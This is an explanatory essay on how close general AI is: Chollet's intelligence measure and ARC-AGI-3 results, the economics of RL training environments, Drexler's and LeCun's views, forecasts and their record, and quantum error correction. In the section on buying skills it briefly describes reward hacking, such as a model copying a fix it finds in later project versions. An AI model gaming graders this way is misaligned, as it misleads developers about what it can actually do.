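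In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence suggested that neural networks were close to such a table. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet allowed that later neural networks might generalise better, but said that high skill alone could never show that they did.

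His definition of intelligence is a measure of efficiency. Leaving out some refinements, a system's intelligence over a set of tasks is the average over those tasks of

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contained before it started the task. Experience is the relevant new information it took in while practising. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither priors nor experience supplies, which the system has to work out for itself. The full version also weights each task by how much we value it.

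Suppose two systems become equally good at a new game, with a skill of 1. The first starts with 10% of the solution, gets 40% from practice and works out the remaining 50%. Chollet's measure of intelligence divides the share a system works out by the share it started with or got from practice, so the first scores $0.5/0.5 = 1$. The second also starts with 10%, but gets 80% by practising on nearly every situation that can arise, so it scores $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. Both would get the same result on a test of skill, but the first is nine times as intelligent by Chollet's measure.

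Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet defines the shares by the length of the shortest program that does a given job, and no general procedure can find that length. He offers the formula as a guide to designing better tests and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition. His own test, ARC, uses small visual puzzles that should need only the knowledge people are born with, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish.

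*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it entirely. A more practical problem with using Chollet's ratio to judge whether AI can do people's work is that it counts prior knowledge against a system. An experienced accountant would get a low score on a new client's books because of how much they already know, but would still be the right person to hire.

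Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the only goal is to do the task as specified. His distinction matters much more for unsupervised work, where a system will meet situations its developer didn't plan for. Skill that comes from training data or built-in knowledge helps there only if the developer happened to cover something similar enough.

### Chollet on the 2026 results

The newest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. Developers can easily make a system skilled at a particular game by building in prior knowledge of it. With hand-built software around it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

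When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the first scores, all below 1%, would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But he also believed that OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" in 2025 on computing to train models for the previous version, using the public puzzles to generate more like them. In remarks to Fast Company, which funkervogt reproduces in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called this "preemptive brute forcing" and predicted that developers would do the same with ARC-AGI-3 at greater expense.

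Scores did then rise rapidly, and Chollet's two statements suggest different interpretations of that rise. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, mostly takes the more favourable one and describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, also admits that it appears to have been wrong to expect AI to need more moves than people even when it solved a game. With OpenAI's own memory features switched on, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

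Moves in an unfamiliar game are a rough measure of experience, so this result counts against the separate-skills view on Chollet's own terms. It isn't conclusive, because practice on thousands of similar games would have given Astra larger priors, and outsiders don't know what it practised on. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

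### How developers buy a skill

Outsiders can't see the training data, but they can find out some of what developers order. In January 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the setting it takes them in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually software or another language model that marks the result against a list of criteria.

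Coding is the clearest example of how developers turn ordinary work into scored tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe an automated process that they expect is similar to those the big developers use. It starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to public software projects. For each suitable change, a language model works out how to install the project as it stood before the change. The process then runs the project's tests and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the programmer's fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before has broken. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty proposed changes. During training, the model being trained is given the broken version and gets credit if its fix passes the tests.

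A task must also be the right difficulty. Because training depends on differences between a model's attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of at least one success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks in every field it cares about.

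The interviewees' most common worry was reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to teach. In a coding task, for example, a careless designer may leave later versions of the project where the model can find them and copy the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking, which have to start again with each new kind of task.

Prices vary a lot, but the interviews and Kourabi and Patel's reporting give a rough idea:

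| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. By early 2026 the fastest growth was in office work such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write and grade the tasks for their own fields. Demand for photography, music and design had also grown.

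The industry would look roughly like this if the contingent explanation were right. If training a model on software repairs also made it good at expense reports, developers would have less reason to pay people to build expense-report exercises.

### Weak transfer or cheap practice

Less reason is not no reason, though, because targeted practice may simply be cheap. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at accounting and already owns plenty of coding tasks. Training on either kind of task costs about $2,400 in computing, and a new accounting task costs another $1,000. Let $t$ be the improvement in accounting that a coding task brings, as a fraction of what an accounting task brings. The same improvement then costs $2{,}400/t$ dollars through coding and 3,400 dollars through accounting. Buying the accounting task is cheaper whenever

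$$t < \frac{2{,}400}{3{,}400} \approx 0.71.$$

So the developer might sensibly buy accounting tasks even if 70% of the benefit of coding practice carried over. The threshold rises to 92% for a $200 task and falls to 55% for a $2,000 task. The thresholds would be lower if the developer also wanted better coding, since the coding tasks would bring two benefits. But at these prices, the market's existence can't show that transfer is weak.

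Kourabi and Patel trace better performance at making slides and spreadsheets directly to extra reinforcement learning. This counts against the most extreme form of the deep explanation, in which a developer can only raise one general ability, everything else follows from it, and targeted practice is useless.

People in the trade also behave as though some transfer exists. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good tasks should draw on common skills. The founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities, which implies that some other tasks carry over better. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI improves performance across the board by combining data from its separate programmes and feeding it into an earlier stage of training. None of these people published a measurement of transfer, and some sell environments.

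The number of tasks each new field needs would be better evidence. To reach the same standard in the twentieth field as in the second, developers should need to buy far fewer tasks if skills transfer strongly between fields, and about as many if skills are separate. Developers could probably check this from their own records, but most of the trade in tasks is private.

### Drexler's services

Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested in 2019 that AI could become capable of nearly everything without anyone building a general agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence*, for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Broad competence comes from combining a great many services.

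The services are "comprehensive" because one of them is the development of new services. When no existing service meets a need, people can use AI tools to build one. The collection's range then keeps growing, and AI can speed up AI research, without any single system that learns everything or pursues its own goals. In this picture, there may never be a day when AGI arrives, even though AI ends up doing most of what people expected AGI to do.

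The main argument against Drexler's model is that agents would be more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that a system that acts for itself will outcompete one that only offers results to a person, because it doesn't have to wait for the person and can choose what to learn next. When a job is divided into services, someone also has to decide how to divide it and notice when one service's output is wrong for the next. That coordination is a large part of running a clinical trial, for example.

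Developments since 2019 have gone partly against Drexler. Much of AI's breadth now comes from single general-purpose models that translate, write software and answer medical questions, whereas his account might have led people to expect separate products. But companies often use these models as he described, giving a copy of the model a bounded task and some tools, then ending the session when the task is done. One network can supply many services, so the success of general-purpose models doesn't refute the part of his argument about how people will organise the work.

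The model is most useful here because it separates wide competence from autonomy. A firm could buy almost every kind of intellectual work from AI services and still employ people to decide what to order and whether the results fit together. AI would then be general in range, but no single system could run the firm alone.

### LeCun on specialised human intelligence

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the idea of general intelligence rests on a mistake about people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, give the latest written version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that we think of ourselves as general because we judge by the tasks people can do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Compared with such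 programs, all people are bad at chess, including Carlsen.

Chollet made much the same point in 2019. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. The two problems look almost identical, but evolution prepared people only for the first, which resembles finding one's way around.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, a brain can learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

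They are probably right about that, but it hardly affects whether AGI is close. The standard for AGI is what capable people can do, so an AI doesn't have to solve problems that no person can solve, and the narrower the range of human abilities is, the less an AI has to match.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which any two learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. That average gives equal weight to problems with no pattern, and Chollet points out that the problems we care about in our universe are not distributed that way. Law, accounting and programming share language, arithmetic and much common knowledge, and the theorem does not rule out one system being good at all three.

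Their argument from limited resources is better. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each of them, because the tasks compete for the same adjustable numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist system. They would build the strongest specialists and combine them into systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed", which is close to Drexler's model.

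That seems likely for fields where small gains in accuracy matter. But a general AI only has to match capable people, and it could use the specialised protein system as a tool, as a biologist does. Goldfeder and colleagues count specialisation within a single model as support for their view, since some networks send each query to a specialised subset of their parts. A customer, though, still uses such a network as one system that does many jobs.

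The paper proposes replacing AGI with a goal that is in some ways more ambitious. The goal is AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and at useful tasks they can't, with progress measured by how fast it learns. So the paper doesn't argue that AI will stay narrow. LeCun's doubts about timing depend more on a separate claim that present language models are the wrong design, partly because their errors build up over long outputs. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, it gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes, so it matters less the better models are at correcting them.

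### Fragmented progress can still be fast

Even if AI progress is a collection of separate skills, general AI isn't necessarily a long way off, because developers may be able to train models in a very large number of those skills. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by just putting an "insane number of things" into the training data.

A rough calculation suggests that they could get quite far. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. At that number per field, $1 billion would cover about 20 to 200 fields. Computing for 5 million tasks would add about $12 billion, which is less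 than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026.

The number of tasks a field needs is the weakest part of this estimate. Coding may be unusually demanding, or unusually easy because tests already exist for so much software. Still, the estimate shows that buying skills one at a time isn't prohibitively expensive for companies of this size.

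The price could also fall as AI takes over more of the work. Language models already set up coding environments and plant bugs in working software to create new exercises, and some companies are trying to get them to write the grading criteria. This is an early form of Drexler's service for developing services. If this approach works well in other fields, AI could acquire separate skills faster and faster even with no transfer between them.

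There are limits besides money. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that managing the experts was harder than finding them. Some companies don't want agents on their sites. Amazon has blocked most agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Good graders are also hard to build for work whose quality becomes clear only months later, such as hiring or choosing a research project.

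AI would probably be able to do a wide range of tasks before it could work unsupervised. Suppose paid-for training covers 95% of the tasks in a job, the job involves 20 tasks a day, and the uncovered ones turn up at random. The chance of meeting at least one uncovered task on a given day is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. With 99% coverage, it is still about 18%. If skills are separate, AI could do most of the work in most office jobs fairly soon, but someone would still have to be on hand for the rest.

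## The view that general AI is further off, and what forecasters expect

Someone can think that AI models are becoming general and still expect them to take a decade or more to be able to do every job. On this middle view, models still lack some abilities that most jobs need. Much of the world's work also depends on steps that better software can't speed up, such as building factories and waiting for experiments to finish.

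### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds roughly this view. In November 2026 he discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and detailed scenarios about AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree mainly about how likely AI is to improve so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts this at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

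Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably speed up a lot, and he expects today's weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Erdil doubts that the speed-up would go so far. With a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data, the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would have to make AI many tenfold more efficient to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he doesn't think the evidence justifies more. Weak evidence is a good reason not to be confident that the loop will run that far, but it isn't a reason to choose 20% over 40%. Both men accept that the gap between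 their probabilities isn't huge.

Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance of happening by 2040. Full automation is a different event from surpassing every expert, but treating them as the same gives a rough idea of what he believes. A 20% chance before 2029 is about 10% a year, while going from 20% to 50% over the following twelve years takes only about 4% a year. So Erdil takes seriously the possibility of drastic change in the next two years, and his 2040 median reflects how slow he thinks progress will be if that doesn't happen.

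Erdil's predictions for 2027 are bold for someone with a median forecast of 2040. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. Mastering the basics of almost any new game is one of the tasks that Marcus and Brundage listed as evidence for AGI. Erdil evidently thinks an AI could do that and still be many years from replacing everyone. If both predictions come true by the end of 2027 and people are still directing AI research, that would favour his view, whereas AI companies no longer needing human researchers by then would favour Kokotajlo's.

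Erdil has given later dates for other events. In an earlier interview with Patel, he estimated about 2045 for an AI that could do everything a remote worker does. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 as his median for American economic growth above 5% a year. He may have changed his mind since. But the 2045 date was for work done entirely on a computer, so robots and factories can't have been his only reason for expecting a long wait.

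### Missing abilities

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said the agents of the time were poor at using a computer and couldn't remember what someone had told them, so nobody could employ them as they would a person. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after that interview, can operate ordinary software through the screen. His point about memory has held up better, since a model's internal numbers still normally stay fixed after training.

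The philosopher Toby Ord expected slower progress for a different reason. In October 2025 he estimated from published charts that developers needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long. A 10,000-fold increase is possible only while the training budget is small. Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown among released models so far. Ord could still be right, because his argument applies most strongly once reinforcement learning already takes up much of a developer's computing.

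People who agree on what models lack can still disagree about when general AI will arrive. For a year and a half, Patel was one of the main people arguing that models are much less useful at work because they learn poorly. He still thinks so, and calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a model like GPT-6 can automate all office work. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030.

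Demis Hassabis has moved in the same direction. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in April he named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems. By October he expected AGI in two to three years. A list of missing abilities supports a long timeline only if there is also reason to think researchers will take a long time to develop them.

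### Work that AI can't easily speed up

geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, bases the case for delay on experience of making hardware. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes, and a ship from China takes three weeks however clever the customer's software is. A chip takes about three months to make.

If a team needs five versions of a chip to get it right, and each version takes one month to design and three to manufacture, the project takes 20 months. If AI did the design work instantly, the project would still take 15 months. Better simulation might save more time by letting the team make fewer versions, but someone would have to find out whether the simulation was accurate enough.

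AI research has its own delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers face ambiguous goals and that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. It cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Both forecasts look low now that METR has estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice that of 2024–25, although that estimate covers only one company.

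Employers may also be slow to use what AI can do. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists what share of Americans would be in the labour force in 2050. The share in 2025 was 62.6%. The median forecast was 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of only about four percentage points.

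These delays matter much more for automating the whole economy than for building an AI that can do intellectual work alone. Such an AI could exist for years before most employers reorganised around it, so someone who expects full automation in 2040 could still agree that general autonomous AI is close.

### What the forecasts measure

In one of the most recent forecasts, reported by Inc. Russia in late November, Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Demis Hassabis gives a similar date, though he requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he has proposed testing a system by giving it only what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

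The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower, which Lee (2026) describes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* as an automated coder, an AI that can replace people for all coding at an AI company.

Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the timelines of a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results AI Impacts published in September 2026. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises prediction markets and models based on computing power.

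| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Median, or closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Legg | AGI | November 2026 | 65% by 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, for AI Futures | AI replaces human coders at an AI company | April 2026 | 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Prediction markets and computing-based models | AGI, on various definitions | Early 2026 | 2030s |
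| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation is fully automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |

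The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, more than twice the gap between Kokotajlo's 2027 and the expert panel's 2050. The survey's gap is very hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

In VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, an occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than workers, whether or not anyone has replaced them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the occupations question also requires economic deployment, which this wording doesn't support. Respondents may have had deployment in mind anyway. They may also have pictured a particular job, such as nursing, and found it harder to imagine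 a machine doing that than doing "every task". The survey's organisers say they don't know why the difference is so large.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question defines AGI strictly. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour, and it must be on sale, so a company's unreleased model wouldn't count. An AI that could do the work of an average accountant, lawyer and programmer without supervision would fail this test, but many people would call it AGI. Legg has used a much lower standard for what he calls "minimal AGI", which has to do the sorts of thinking people can typically do.

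The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the panel gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which would put the median without the assumption at around 2057. These estimates are approximate because medians from many people don't combine exactly.

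Some of the short forecasts are also conditional. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That forecast assumes nobody slows development down, and several companies say they want to slow it.

The survey's age also matters, because the AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when the group published them. But in December 2025 Hassabis still thought AGI could be five to ten years away. The survey's organisers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample probably has too few people from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the organisers looked for names. Those employees may know more about unreleased models, but they also have more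 reason to believe their work will succeed.

Definitions and conditions therefore explain much of the spread in forecasts, but not all of it. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave their 20% and 50% for the same event in the same conversation, and their disagreement is about how AI research works.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. This is not a steady trend that can be extrapolated. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had already found a median of 2040 to 2050 in a poll they first reported in 2014, though they surveyed a different group of experts and used their own definition.

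These long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, but many shorter-range ones can. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of results and finds that most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, usually by a little.

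Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. These are famous unsolved problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann Hypothesis. He had produced the proof with Claude.

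The Riemann proof is more than 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed independent technical checks by 27 November and that the main ones succeeded. The institute that awards the prizes hasn't accepted the proof yet. A person also worked on it, so it may not count as AI solving the problem unaided. Even so, a forecast of 2054 now looks far too late.

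Todd did better than most forecasters but still underestimated AI progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. One of his mistakes was to assume that scores rise by a steady number of percentage points, although going from 2% to 4% can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated the pace of progress on a more practical measure. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks an AI could complete 80% of the time would be those that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. In May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

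Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output and employment by now. But superforecasters underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Overall, the record counts against the view that AI itself would improve slowly. It counts much less against the view, held by Erdil and others, that AI will improve quickly but take a long time to replace workers.

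Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two may be a poor guide to whose long-term view to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected very advanced AI after 2030 did only slightly better on the 2025 questions than people who expected it by 2030, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Two well-known predictions that mention 2027 are also harder to score than they look. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, so each of its years has taken about 13 to 17 months. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". By its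 own count, two of its ten predictions for the previous year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. Lee points out that the new prediction doesn't define AGI, so it isn't clear how anyone will score it.

### Whether present methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, for a March 2025 report. It asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, and 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Most of the progress described above came later, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

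A newer survey found opinion more evenly split. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods were enough, and 26.2% said that they might be.

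Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the margin of error on that 52.4% would be almost ten percentage points either way, so the survey can't show that most researchers think a breakthrough is necessary. The two surveys also had different questions and different respondents, so the fall from 76% to 52% may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

In the same Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 18% must have thought so while also saying that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. These respondents expect the breakthrough within about five years, unless they think it has already happened.

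## What quantum computers can do at the end of 2026

Some people hope quantum computers will provide this kind of breakthrough. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) lists AI among the fields they could transform. That depends partly on whether anyone has useful quantum algorithms for machine learning, and partly on the machines, which can still run only fairly short calculations.

### Qubits and interference

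An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, which are physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, $a$ for 0 and $b$ for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and destroys the superposition.

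Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. For example, one operation turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes of $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 1, and turns 1 into a superposition with amplitudes of $1/\sqrt{2}$ for 0 and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ for 1. If we start with 0, apply the operation once and measure, we are equally likely to get 0 or 1. If we apply it twice before measuring, the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of $1/2$ and $-1/2$, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 add up to 1, so the result is always 0. This effect is called interference.

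Describing $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ amplitudes, one for each possible string of $n$ bits. For 300 qubits, that is more amplitudes than there are particles in the known universe, but measuring those qubits gives just 300 bits.

A quantum program can put 50 qubits into a superposition of all $2^{50}$ possible answers and check every one in a single pass. But measuring the qubits then gives one answer at random, with about a one in $10^{15}$ chance of it being right, which is no better than guessing. It's therefore misleading to say that a quantum computer tries all the answers at once. To do better than guessing, an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers mostly cancel. Researchers know how to get a very large speedup this way for only some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

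### How error correction works

Physical qubits are easy to disturb. Quantinuum's Helios computer has 98 qubits, each held in a trapped ion. An operation on two of them typically goes wrong about 8 times in 10,000, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). At that rate, a program with 1,000 such operations has a 45% chance of running without an error, and one with 10,000 has a 0.03% chance. The physicist John Preskill estimates that a wide range of scientific and commercial uses would take billions or trillions of operations (*Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, Quantum Frontiers).

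Ordinary computers can protect a bit by copying it. But nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and reading it directly can disturb it, as Market Business News' *Researchers bring quantum chaos under control across 100 qubits* explains. Quantum error correction instead spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures selected combinations of these physical qubits, which reveals signs of errors without revealing the information. A program called a decoder then works out which errors probably caused those signs.

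A larger code has more redundancy but also more parts that can fail. The redundancy wins only when the physical error rate $p$ is below a threshold $p_{\text{thr}}$. Above the threshold, encoding defeats its own purpose, as the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) puts it. Below it, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{thr}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2},$$

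where $d$ is the code's distance, a measure of its size. Increasing the distance by two divides the logical error rate by a suppression factor $\Lambda \approx p_{\text{thr}}/p$.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported a surface code working below its threshold on Google's Willow chip. A surface code of distance $d$ needs $2d^2-1$ physical qubits for one logical qubit. At distance 7, the logical error rate was $1.43 \times 10^{-3}$ per cycle of error correction. The error rate fell by a factor of $\Lambda = 2.14$ each time the distance increased by two.

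To reach an error rate of one in a million per cycle, that rate has to fall by a factor of 1,430. The number of steps $k$ must satisfy

$$2.14^k \geq 1{,}430, \qquad k \geq \frac{\ln 1{,}430}{\ln 2.14} \approx 9.5.$$

Going from distance 7 to distance 27 takes ten steps of two, and a distance-27 code needs $2 \times 27^2 - 1 = 1{,}457$ physical qubits. Google projects the same figures. A chip with a million qubits as good as Willow's would therefore hold fewer than 700 logical qubits of this quality.

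Halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error rate at distance 27 by a factor of about $2^{14}$, or 16,000. But the formula may not hold at very low error rates. Google's team also ran a simpler code up to distance 29 and found that the logical error rate stopped falling at around $10^{-10}$, which is too high for many applications. About once an hour, a burst of errors affected about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team didn't know why.

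### The best logical qubits so far

Quantinuum has since reported a much lower error rate. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested a different code on Helios in October. Its logical qubits had about 550 errors per million cycles at distance 3, 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, so each increase in distance reduced errors about twelvefold. Google's best figure is 772 per million, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

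The distance-7 code used 73 physical qubits, including those that check for errors. If the scaling continued, distance 9 would bring the error rate below one in a million with 121 physical qubits, compared with 1,457 for Willow. However, the decoding times that Lavasani and colleagues give imply that Helios takes a few milliseconds to complete a cycle, while Willow takes 1.1 microseconds.

The record rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles each, with a 68% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 errors per million. Helios can hold only one distance-7 logical qubit at a time, and the experiment tested that qubit's ability to store information, not to compute.

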